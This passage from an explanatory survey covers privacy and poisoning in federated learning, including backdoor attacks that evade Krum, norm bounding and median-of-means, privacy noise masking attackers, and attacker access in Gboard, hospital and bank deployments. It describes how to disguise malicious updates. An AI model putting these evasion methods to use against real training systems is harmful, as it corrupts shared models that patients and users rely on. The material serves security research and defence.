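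The alternative is to count the statistics as part of the leakage that γ measures in AnoFel's game, in which case the privacy noise has to cover them too. If a client adds noise to its gradients but sends exact running averages, the message as a whole is not differentially private, because changing one record can change the averages and no noise hides that change.

If clients send running averages of their batch statistics to the server, the security definition has to give them to the adversary, because the server sees them. When clients keep the averages private, a proof can still give them to the adversary as a precaution, but an attack that relies on them is less realistic.

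### Why failed reconstruction doesn't prove indistinguishability

An attacker in a dataset game can compare the client's gradient with those of its two candidate batches, so it doesn't have to search for images. The comparison takes two gradient calculations, while the search in the main experiments of Huang and colleagues took 10,000 rounds of adjustment.

Withholding the batch statistics doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker can calculate them from each candidate. The attack would work even on the original YOLOv8-nano, where every attempt at reconstruction failed, if the client took one step on the whole batch without randomness. Random cropping or dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training, would make the comparison less certain. The attacker could then repeat the calculation many times for each candidate and choose the one whose gradients were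 usually closer to the client's.

The theorem of Du and colleagues doesn't protect the client either. It shows that some batches share a gradient, but the attacker can choose two batches whose gradients differ.

The game is harder if the attacker has one candidate record and doesn't know the rest of the batch. Suppose, as a rough model, that the gradients of the records in a batch have equal lengths and point in independent random directions. The cosine similarity between their sum and any one of them is then about 0.25 for a batch of 16 records and about 0.03 for a batch of 1,000. For a record outside the batch, it would typically be within about 0.0003 of zero in a network with 11.7 million parameters. Real gradients have directions in common, and batch normalisation makes each one depend on the other records, so members would be harder to distinguish from non-members in practice. Still,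 an attacker might be able to detect that a patient's scan was in a batch even if it could not reconstruct any recognisable image from that batch.

Valadi and colleagues do not determine what an attacker can still learn once full reconstruction is no longer possible, such as attributes of the records or patterns that emerge over several rounds.

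## An attacker who knows every honest update: backdoor defences

The attackers considered so far want to learn about other clients' data. A dishonest client may instead want to change what the shared model does, which threatens the model's integrity rather than the secrecy of anyone's records. An attacker that knows what the honest clients are sending can disguise its own update. Hammer and Anvil, a defence framework that Fenaux and colleagues first published in September 2025, assumes an attacker with nearly complete knowledge. They justify this assumption much as cryptographers justify their oracles.

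### Backdoors

In a poisoning attack, a client corrupts training by using false data or submitting a manipulated update. If the attacker only wants to make the model inaccurate, the server can see the drop in accuracy. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally except on inputs with a particular trigger, where it gives the answer the attacker wants. The trigger may be a patch of bright pixels in the corner of an image, or something natural such as a pair of sunglasses.

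Suppose the one-parameter model gets a second parameter, v, and predicts wx + vt, where t is 1 if a record contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The records of A and B don't contain the trigger, so their gradients for v are 0. A malicious client, M, submits a gradient of −300 for v. With three clients and a step size of 0.1, the server raises v from 0 to 10. This raises every prediction for a record with the trigger by 10 and leaves all other predictions unchanged. A and B never correct the change, because their gradients for v remain 0.

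M's −300 is easy to spot beside two zeros. But a real network has no parameter that serves only the trigger, and honest updates differ from one another in every parameter. M can spread the backdoor over many small changes that look like ordinary variation.

### Rejecting outliers and removing backdoors

Fenaux and colleagues classify backdoors by δ, the distance between the malicious update and the mean of the updates, and distinguish two kinds of defence. During training, the "anvil" rejects or limits updates that lie far from the rest. The "hammer" works on the model itself and removes backdoors that came from small deviations.

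Suppose the anvil stops every backdoor with a deviation above δ₁, and the hammer removes every backdoor with a deviation below δ₂. If δ₂ is smaller than δ₁, the attacker can evade both by choosing a deviation between the two. With δ₁ = 10 and δ₂ = 6, for example, a deviation of 8 evades both, and adding a second anvil with a limit of 12 would not stop it. The defender needs a hammer strong enough to remove every backdoor the anvil misses.

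The first version of the framework tested three main types of anvil.

- Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours. It keeps the update with the lowest total and discards all the others.
- Norm bounding shortens any update whose length exceeds a limit.
- Median-of-means divides the clients into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages for each parameter.

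For the hammer, the server retrains the finished model on clean data. Ordinary retraining can leave a backdoor in place, just as clean records never change v in the example. The server therefore repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, to disturb the model enough to remove the backdoor. It also clips the gradients. When Fenaux and colleagues left out the clipping, the model lost its accuracy but kept the backdoor.

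### An attacker that sees the round before it moves

The attacker in Hammer and Anvil knows the server's defence, its parameters and every honest update in the round before submitting its own update. It can therefore simulate the server's calculation and adjust its update until it would pass the defence.

The attacker sees every client's update, but not the raw data. An ordinary client learns only how the model changed, and only after the round ends. The attacker's extra access could be enough to win a privacy game, but a backdoor attacker uses it only to disguise the malicious update.

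An ordinary client can't see every honest update, and secure aggregation would hide them even from the server. Without secure aggregation, the server sees them all, but a dishonest server could put a backdoor into the model without a client's help. This access is more realistic for an intruder who can read the server's traffic but can't alter the model, or in a system where clients post unencrypted updates publicly.

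Fenaux and colleagues argue, as cryptographers do, that a defence that withstands a nearly all-knowing attacker also withstands weaker ones. They don't claim that such attackers are common. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows the defence and that only the key is secret. If the attacker also knows the honest updates, the defender has few secrets left besides the clean data and the server's random choices.

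### How the attacks get past single defences

Full information makes a weakness in Krum easy to exploit. Suppose, roughly, that each honest update lies a distance s from a common centre, in its own random direction. Two honest updates are then about 1.41s apart, because their deviations are at right angles, but each is only about s from their mean. An update that deviates from the mean by r in another direction is √(s² + r²) from each honest one. If r is less than s, this update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum ranks it above them.

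The attacker trains an update with a backdoor, then moves it towards the honest mean until Krum would select it. With a single malicious client among 20, Krum chose the malicious update in every epoch. Between 40 and 60 percent of that update came from the backdoored version and the rest from the honest mean. The attack also improved the model's ordinary accuracy, because Krum normally uses only one client's update, whereas the malicious update contained the average of all the honest ones. An attacker with several clients can submit identical copies, which have zero distance between them.

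The attacks on norm bounding and median-of-means in the first version need no knowledge of honest updates. Against norm bounding, the attacker scales its update to exactly the permitted length. With 8 malicious clients among 20, this worked at every limit that Fenaux and colleagues tried. Tighter limits only delayed the backdoor and reduced accuracy by up to 20 percent. Against median-of-means, the malicious clients submit very large updates, which drag their groups' averages to one side. This shifts the median only slightly for each parameter, but always in the attacker's favour. With 20 clients, the attack needed two malicious ones to succeed.

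These two results are therefore more worrying in practice than the attack on Krum, even though all three appear under the same threat model. A client that knows the permitted length can carry out the attack on norm bounding without seeing anyone else's update.

### What the combined defences achieved

In the first version, Fenaux and colleagues trained image-recognition models on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which 1, 2, 4 or 8 were malicious. They tested each number with two types of trigger, which made eight settings. They counted an attack as successful if the final model gave the attacker's answer for at least half of the images with the trigger. The table shows the number of settings in which each anvil, combined with retraining, stopped the attack, and the average accuracy of the eight final models.

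| Anvil | Settings defended, 2,000 clean images | Accuracy | Settings defended, 500 clean images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 79.6% | 1 of 8 | 72.6% |
| Norm bounding | 4 of 8 | 84.1% | 6 of 8 | 72.8% |
| Median-of-means | 3 of 8 | 79.3% | 7 of 8 | 55.9% |
| Median-of-means, repeated 10 times | 3 of 8 | 81.4% | 7 of 8 | 58.7% |
| Krum | 8 of 8 | 74.1% | 8 of 8 | 61.3% |

Only the combination with Krum withstood every attack. It also worked on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 when clients had different mixtures of images. The other combinations' anvils let through backdoors that the hammer couldn't remove, which fits the idea of a gap.

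In the later version, Fenaux and colleagues broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients among 20, and often with one. They did not defeat three combinations, which pair retraining with Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics. FLAME groups updates by direction to find outliers, and Multi-Metrics uses several measures of distance at once. The first version's recommendation rested on Krum alone, so the later results suggest that the principle doesn't depend on one rule for rejecting updates.

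Retraining accounts for only part of the accuracy lost to the full defence. Fenaux and colleagues report that retraining on 2,000 images lowered the accuracy of models trained with Krum by at most 4.05 percentage points. But Krum had already made those models less accurate by discarding 19 of every 20 updates. The full defence lowered accuracy by nearly nine points compared with models trained with plain averaging under attack, which averaged 82.8 percent before retraining. With 500 images, retraining alone lowered accuracy by between 10 and 18 points.

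The server also needs clean data of the same kind as the clients' data. In their experiments, Fenaux and colleagues set aside 1 to 4 percent of the training images for the server, and they expect a real server to collect its data independently. That may be simple for photographs, but a server for a group of hospitals would need representative patient records, and the hospitals may have chosen federated learning because no central party can hold such records.

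A server with enough clean data may not need the federation much. On MNIST, a model trained only on the server's 2,400 images was 94.7 percent accurate, while the least accurate defended federated model reached 97.4 percent.

### What an undefeated defence has shown

The argument from cryptography depends on the premise that no attacker with full information can plant a backdoor. The experiments show only that particular attacks fail, so they don't establish that premise.

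The reduction for pFedCKKS covers every feasible attacker, including those using methods not yet invented. Hammer and Anvil has no such reduction. Its tests cover one way of using the honest updates, so an attacker who knows less but has a better method might still succeed.

A better attack might focus on the hammer. Fenaux and colleagues' attack makes the deviation as large as the anvil allows, on the assumption that larger deviations are harder to remove. Some of their own results don't fit this assumption. They describe the existing attack Neurotoxin as making small changes and another, model replacement, as making large ones. Without the anvil, retraining reduced the success rate of model replacement from nearly 100 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, but Neurotoxin still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time.

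One possible explanation is that small changes in the same direction add up over many rounds, which the deviation of a single update doesn't capture. The direction of a change may also matter as much as its size. Fenaux and colleagues tested Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive retraining. With 8 malicious clients, retraining alone reduced its success from 95.5 to 35.7 percent. An attacker could try to combine that approach with full knowledge of the honest updates.

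A defence can also count as "undefeated" when the attacker has much more than a negligible advantage. In the worst setting for Krum with 2,000 clean images, the final model gave the attacker's answer for 36 percent of images with the trigger. Fenaux and colleagues count this as a successful defence because it is below half. If a trigger got someone past a face-recognition lock at that rate, an attacker with three independent attempts would get in about 74 percent of the time.

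An attack that relies on full information can reveal weaknesses that simpler tests miss, though it doesn't show that an ordinary client could succeed. Krum by itself held Neurotoxin and a standard backdoor attack to a success rate of about 4 percent or less. Model replacement got past Krum, but it left the model at most 34 percent accurate on ordinary images, which a server would probably notice. The attack with full information succeeded about 97 percent of the time or more, while the model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 60 percent. A designer who had tested only Neurotoxin and the standard attack would have trusted a defence that depended on the attacker not knowing the honest updates.

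Reported attack results can also mislead because of flaws in the experiments. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark, *BackFed*, because researchers were testing backdoors under very different conditions. The paper's conference version reports that many studies rely on unrealistic threat models and that errors in the published code of several attacks inflated their results.

### Estimating the honest updates

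An ordinary client can't read the honest updates, but it may be able to guess what they look like. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attacker that sees only the data of the clients it controls. The attacker trains a model honestly on each client's data, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across these models, and shifts each parameter by up to zσ from its mean. If z is small enough, the result looks like another honest model.

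The right z depends on the defence. Trimmed mean discards the values of each parameter that lie farthest from the median and averages the rest. Suppose the attacker controls 24 of 50 clients. It needs a majority of 26 to control the median, so it wants at least two honest clients to have values farther from the mean than its own. Baruch and colleagues set z at the point that 2 in 50 values exceed, which is 1.75. But only 26 clients are honest, so about one of them would lie beyond that point. For two honest clients to lie beyond it, z should be about 1.43.

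Their backdoor experiments used a much smaller shift of 0.2, with 12 malicious clients among 51. The attack aimed to make the model assign the label 0 to any image with a bright square of 5 by 5 pixels in its corner. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 81 percent of the time against trimmed mean, 95 percent against Krum and 84 percent against Bulyan, a defence that combines the two. Ordinary accuracy fell from 59.6 percent to between 52 and 56 percent, a drop that might not raise suspicion when the server is training a new model.

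With plain averaging, the same trigger worked only 7 percent of the time, because the honest majority diluted the malicious updates. Krum did worst because it passed on one malicious update undiluted. A single client can still overwhelm plain averaging with a large enough update. In another experiment on MNIST with larger shifts, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging.

The rough model of Krum gives an idea of how much full information adds. If the attacker estimates the honest mean from k clients of its own, the estimate is off by about s/√k. This error uses up part of the deviation that Krum tolerates, leaving

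r < s√(1 − 1/k).

An attacker that has to estimate the honest mean has no room for a backdoor if it controls one client. With two clients it has 71 percent of the room it would have if it knew the mean, and with four it has 87 percent. The finding that a single client can defeat Krum therefore depends heavily on full information, while an attacker with four clients could do nearly as well by estimating. A client may also be able to work out the previous round's honest mean from the shared model, as M did earlier, but under Krum the change in the model reveals only the one update the server selected.

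These calculations assume that all clients have similar data, as Baruch and colleagues did. They point out that this is usually false in federated learning. If the attacker's clients are children's hospitals and the others treat adults, its estimate of the mean may be badly wrong. But when honest updates differ more from one another, a malicious one is harder to detect. In the published version of *A Little Is Enough*, the attack works only if the variance between clients' gradients is high enough.

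The defences' designers claimed to withstand attackers who knew everyone's data, and the attacker in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) knows far less. The defences fail because their designers assumed that honest updates lie close together and harmful ones far away. Whether that assumption holds depends on the training data, not on the attacker's access. A NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, summarised the paper's message as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work" and asked whether this was a tautology. That would be a fair objection if the attack needed more access than the designers had allowed.

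In *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Krauß, König and colleagues use captured clients in a similar way. Their attacker knows the server's code and the measures the defence uses to judge updates. It trains honest models on the clients it controls (two models are enough to define a range) and records the lowest and highest value of each measure. It then trains a backdoored model while keeping every measure within its range.

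In their main experiments, 9 of 20 clients were malicious and the backdoor made the model label green cars as birds. The attacker kept two measures of distance within range in each of seven layers, apart from tiny violations of two of the 28 limits. Krauß and colleagues gave all clients similar data to make the attack harder, since differing data would have widened the ranges. They call earlier evaluations of defences "inadequate and unrealistic" because the attackers adapted poorly or not at all. A test can thus be unrealistic because its attacker is too weak, even if it controls a generous share of the clients.

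Privacy noise can also help an attacker hide. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) challenges earlier research suggesting that differential privacy makes federated learning more robust against backdoors. It found that defences can filter out malicious clients that skip the noise, but clients that follow the privacy rules mask the statistical signs of their attack. In the rough model of Krum, noise that doubles the distance s between honest updates and their mean also doubles the deviation that Krum tolerates. A designer who adds noise to win a dataset game may therefore have to strengthen the backdoor defences.

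### Granting one extra power instead of all of them

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) starts with an attacker that knows the protocol and its parameters but not the honest clients' updates, data or random choices in local training. Each malicious client also has the clean dataset it held before the attacker took control. This is close to what a real attacker would have after seizing some clients and studying the software.

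SLVR tests each client's update on data from other clients and keeps the updates that improve accuracy most. A group of servers does this on data split into secret shares, so no single server sees the updates or the test data. Unlike the hammer, SLVR doesn't need a public or central collection of clean data. But malicious clients can supply false test data to make honest updates look harmful and their own look helpful.

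Choi and colleagues let the attacker set the scores from its own clients directly, instead of searching for the most damaging test data. The attacker gives every malicious update the highest possible score, 1, and every honest update the lowest, −1. Probably no real dataset could produce those scores. Choi and colleagues prove that no test data would help the attacker more, so their results cover any false data that a client might submit. This applies the cryptographers' argument to one part of the attack.

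With 10 malicious clients among 100, models trained on CIFAR-10 with SLVR were about 73 percent accurate under attacks adapted to the defence. With the four other defences, which check the length or direction of updates, accuracy was between 12 and 29 percent. Under simpler attacks, such as reversing the sign of an update, accuracy was at least 77 percent with every defence, so those attacks would not have revealed this gap.

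Choi and colleagues call their result an empirical lower bound on SLVR's robustness. The proof supports this only for the test data. The malicious updates came from an existing attack method, and a better method could reduce accuracy below 73 percent. The experiments also measured how far the attacker could reduce overall accuracy. A backdoor that leaves accuracy on ordinary images intact might pass a test based on accuracy.

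## What attackers can see in deployed federated learning

The backdoor experiments let the attacker control anywhere from one in twenty clients to almost half of them, and sometimes see every honest update as well. In a deployed system, an attacker's access depends on how many clients there are, how often the server selects each one and who receives the model. Google has published this information in detail for Gboard, its phone keyboard. There is less public information about deployments in hospitals and banks.

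### Gboard when phones computed the updates

Gboard's language models suggest the next word and correct typing errors, and Google trains separate models for each language and region. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of them. At least 6,500 phones took part in each training round, from populations estimated at 0.83 to 16.6 million. After a phone took part, a timer kept it out of further rounds for 48 to 144 hours, and no phone took part more than eight times in training any one model.

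The selected phones received the current model for training, and the finished model went into the keyboard. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the copy making suggestions is separate from the copy in training. Someone who only types on the phone can't query the copy in training, and has to break into the phone to read that copy.

Google used secure aggregation for only two of these models and found that it slowed training noticeably. For the others, the server could read each phone's update before adding the privacy noise. The published ε therefore limits what anyone can learn from the models, including the intermediate ones sent to phones, but not what the server can learn from the updates.

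Those ε values ranged from 4.49 to 13.69, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports values between 0.98 and 10.19, achieved with a better way of generating the noise. The lowest was for Brazilian Portuguese, where each round used 12,000 phones and each phone took part at most twice.

By the formula used for AnoFel, ε = 4.49 lets an attacker guess correctly up to 98.9 percent of the time, but this greatly overstates the risk here. Google also reports ρ, from a variant of differential privacy that suits the bell-shaped Gaussian noise in Gboard. With such noise, the best possible attack is right with probability

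Φ(√(ρ/2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The model with ε = 4.49 has ρ = 0.25, which gives 64 percent. The two figures differ because ε has to cover even very rare outputs. An output that shifted the attacker's odds by the full factor of e^4.49 would occur in about one training run in a billion.

In this calculation, the attacker tries to distinguish a phone's data from no contribution. In AnoFel's game, the attacker has to distinguish two datasets, which can change the model in opposite directions. This doubles the largest possible difference and raises the success rate to 76 percent. For the least private of the 2023 models, with ε = 13.69 and ρ = 1.86, the success rate is 83 percent in the first case and 97 percent in AnoFel's game. Each guarantee covers only one training run, so a phone that helps train several models reveals more.

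### The move to secure hardware

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that Google uses in production for Gboard. Each phone now encrypts its training data and uploads it once instead of computing updates. Google's servers then train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading the data. A key service releases decryption keys only to programs that the phone's access policy allows. Google publishes those programs, so outsiders can check how they add noise.

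This would hardly count as federated learning under the usual definition, because the data leave the phone. In 2024 Google researchers proposed a definition based on clients' control over how others use their data, regardless of where the computation happens.

The new system also changes how often a phone takes part. When the old system trained one English model, a phone could take part in up to 8 of the first 5,000 rounds. The new system could draw on 11.8 million uploads and used each one at most three times, as far apart as possible, which reduced the noise it needed. The best new model in a live test had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing one, and users typed about equally well with both. Judging by the pairs of ρ and ε Google published earlier, these values correspond to ε of about 4 and 7.5.

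An attacker who controls a phone now has to choose its data before training starts, and never sees an intermediate model. The attacker also can't submit an arbitrary update, because the servers compute all the updates. The operator can't isolate a phone by sending it a special model, and can't remove any noise by filling a round with fake clients, because the published program adds all the noise.

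An operator might still try to restart training from a saved point to get the same round twice with different noise, then average the results. The system prevents this by recording its latest release and blocking restarts from any earlier point. The operator can see which uploads each round uses, but not what they contain.

These protections depend on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known weaknesses. An intruder who defeated the new hardware could get the training data, not just the updates that an intruder on the old system's server could get. The decryption keys expire, after 30 days in one example, but the system enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

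### Hospitals and banks

Fred Hutch (2026), a Seattle member of the Cancer AI Alliance, reported in March that this network of American cancer centres was testing eight projects on de-identified clinical data from four centres. *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (Fred Hutch, 2025) describes how each centre trains a copy of the shared model on its own patients' data and sends the adjusted settings to a central location. Patient records stay behind each centre's firewall, but the adjusted settings are an update in the sense used here.

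In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, a feasibility study at three real sites, all three sites trained in each of 50 rounds, going through their data once per round. With only three sites, any two that collude and know how the server weights the updates can subtract their own updates from the aggregate to recover the third site's, even under secure aggregation.

Hospitals may not always use noise or encryption. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a prototype network of the US National Cancer Institute, proposes making differential privacy or homomorphic encryption mandatory only when both the data and the model are high-risk. For sensitive records and a simple model, such as a linear one, it relies on vetting administrators and restricting permissions. But a simple model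 isn't necessarily safe, since the accuracy guarantee that Diana and colleagues proved for attackers who infer a hidden attribute applies to linear models.

Bottomly and colleagues also describe a risk from the project's lead, who chooses what the hospitals train. A malicious or careless lead could pick a large language model that memorises records, then recover them by prompting it. In oracle terms, the lead can query each hospital with a function to compute on its data, which is more powerful than a query that sets only the model's current parameters.

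For banks, the evidence comes mostly from trials on artificial data. FinTech Global's *Swift AI tests double fraud detection success* (2025) reports on a programme that the payments network Swift ran with 13 institutions. In one trial on 10 million artificial transactions, a jointly trained model was twice as effective at detecting known fraud as one trained on a single dataset.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of five banks with 200,000 transactions each. The researchers came from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, the Bank of New York and other companies. They measured fraud detection with the F1 score, which penalises both missed fraud and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. After 100 rounds, the score was 0.920 without noise, 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1.

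Each ε applies to a single transaction, so a customer with hundreds of transactions has much weaker protection. Roth and colleagues assumed that all participants were honest and left secure aggregation to later work. The model without noise had already scored 0.903 after 20 rounds, so stopping there would give a curious bank 80 fewer observations with little loss in performance.

### From participation rates to query budgets

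The figures for Gboard's English model show how many queries one compromised phone would get. If the server picks 6,500 of 11.8 million phones at random, the chance that it picks a particular phone is 1 in 1,815. Over 5,000 rounds, the phone can expect to take part

5,000 × 6,500 / 11,800,000 = 2.75 times.

Under the old system, participation was less even. One run for a Japanese model had 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed, about 2.3 times each on average. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could therefore take part more often than average by leaving a phone plugged in and on wi-fi, though the timer would still limit the phone's participation.

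An attacker with many phones gets far more queries. If it controls 1,180 of the 11.8 million phones (0.01 percent), an average of 0.65 of them take part in each round. It has at least one phone in about 48 percent of rounds, and in both rounds of about 23 percent of consecutive pairs. Over 5,000 rounds under the old system, it could submit about 3,250 updates and, for more than 1,100 rounds, compare the model before the round with the model after it. Each comparison would show only the noisy total from thousands of phones.

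The table compares access while training one model.

| System | Server or operator | One client | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, updates computed on phones | Sends a model each round; gets up to 8 updates per phone, or only totals under secure aggregation | Submits up to 8 updates; receives the model each time | Unlimited queries to the finished model |
| Gboard, secure hardware | Sets some parameters of a published program; gets noisy models | Submits one dataset, used up to 3 times; sees only the finished model | Unlimited queries to the finished model |
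| Three-site hospital study | Sends a model each round; gets 50 updates per site unless secure aggregation hides them | Submits 50 updates; receives the model each round | Only what the sites release |

The first row gives the maximum for the English model over 5,000 rounds. An outsider can try any number of phrases on the finished keyboard, but every answer comes from the same fixed model. The outsider therefore can't make a phone compute again on its private data. That ability made a second query so useful in the one-parameter example.

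Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) survey when such access is enough to break a client's privacy in *The Federation Strikes Back*. They report that attacks have worked in many different settings, but that clients are safer if they train for many steps before sending an update, as in the gradient-inversion studies.

A typical round is estimated to include hundreds to thousands of devices, or 5 to 10 institutions. A hospital is therefore more exposed than a phone, because fewer other updates hide its own and it takes part in round after round. But one pass over a hospital's data can include many training steps.

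### Whether poisoning research assumed too much

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that poisoning researchers had been studying attackers who don't exist. Papers on leading attacks assumed that up to 25 percent of clients were malicious, and papers on defences allowed for up to 50 percent. For an app with about a billion installations, such as Gboard, 25 percent would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, or take over other people's. They would then have to avoid detection and keep up with software changes, although anyone able to do all this could make more money by stealing passwords.

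They consider two kinds of attacker realistic in a federation of phones. The first can corrupt the training data on up to 0.1 percent of the phones but can't see the model. The second breaks into up to 0.01 percent of the phones, reads the model when the server selects one of them, and submits any update it likes. Neither knows the honest clients' data, which excludes the full-information attacker of Hammer and Anvil.

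Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy. When the server limited the length of each update, attacks within these limits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. More complicated defences did no better, so the researchers questioned whether anyone needs them.

The losses were larger without any defence, and the paper reports them inconsistently. For handwritten characters, the introduction gives a loss of 10 points from arbitrary updates and 2 from corrupted data, while the results section gives about 2 and 5 respectively.

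The result without a defence also depends on the size of the simulation. The handwriting experiment had 34,000 clients and ran for 500 rounds, with 50 clients selected per round. If 0.01 percent of the clients are malicious, the server selects a malicious one only about 2.5 times in the whole run. With Gboard's 6,500 phones per round and the same share, about half the rounds would include at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a single enormous update can ruin the model under plain averaging. They also measured each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached, so a model ruined late in training could still score well.

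Gboard's main protection is the clipping it already uses for differential privacy, which limits each phone's influence on the average to about 1 part in 6,500.

An attacker also needs fewer phones to reach these percentages when the group of users is small. Google trains Gboard's models by language and region, so the attacker needs a share of one group's phones rather than of all billion installations. For European Portuguese, with about 830,000 phones, 0.01 percent is 83 phones, which would cost about $2,100 at $25 each. One percent would cost about $210,000, although the attacker would still have to break into the phones and pay engineers.

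In a federation of 20 hospitals, a single malicious hospital is 5 percent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, however, that an attacker is unlikely to control an institution for long, because institutions sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. They contrast such control with ordinary data breaches, which are brief and only steal information. Their argument is reasonable for poisoning but doesn't cover privacy, because an attacker may need only a brief theft of stored updates or models to learn about patients.

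The study also leaves out backdoors. According to an appendix, changing labels in the training data can alone insert a backdoor despite leading defences, but it does not reduce overall accuracy.

Later work has taken up only part of the criticism. BackFed, the backdoor benchmark, makes a similar criticism, but the Hammer and Anvil experiments use shares of malicious clients that are realistic for a small consortium, not for a network of phones. Gboard's new system prevents a compromised phone from submitting an update of its choice, which rules out the more powerful of the two realistic attackers.

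### Designing for more than the current settings

Defenders of demanding definitions can reply that a deployment's settings are a poor basis for a lasting guarantee because they can change. Between 2023 and 2026, Gboard changed what phones upload, who computes the updates and how often each phone's data are used. A proof that relied on phones sending only updates would not apply to the new system. If Google had to return to the old system, for example because of a hardware flaw, phones would again receive intermediate models.

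Participants may also collude, as the calculations for 1,180 phones and three hospitals show. Bottomly and colleagues think a malicious insider at a medical centre is unlikely and worry more about federations with outside partners.

An intruder who arrives after training may find stored copies of earlier updates. Some systems are designed to store less. Gboard's 2023 software could add noise without storing the exact totals, and the software in the multiple sclerosis study kept only the final round's weights. But a dishonest participant could keep its own copy of every model it received.

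Kairouz (2024), a Google researcher and one of Shejwalkar's co-authors, warns in *Navigating Privacy Risks in (Large) Language Models* against the opposite mistake of designing only for the worst case. Differential privacy assumes the most revealing pair of datasets and an attacker with unlimited computing power who sees the model after every round. Kairouz considers it more realistic to assume an attacker who can only query the finished model, controls none of the training and wants to recover a whole record.

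He describes a way to measure how much this difference in access matters. A tester adds about a thousand fake clients whose updates point in random directions, trains the model once and checks how closely the result aligns with each fake update. Random directions not used in training should align with the result only by chance, so any excess alignment shows how much the model retains about individual clients. The tester can convert that excess into an estimate of ε for an attacker who sees only the finished model or for one who sees every round. The estimate applies only to the access tested, so the tester would have to repeat the measurement if the deployment gave attackers more access.
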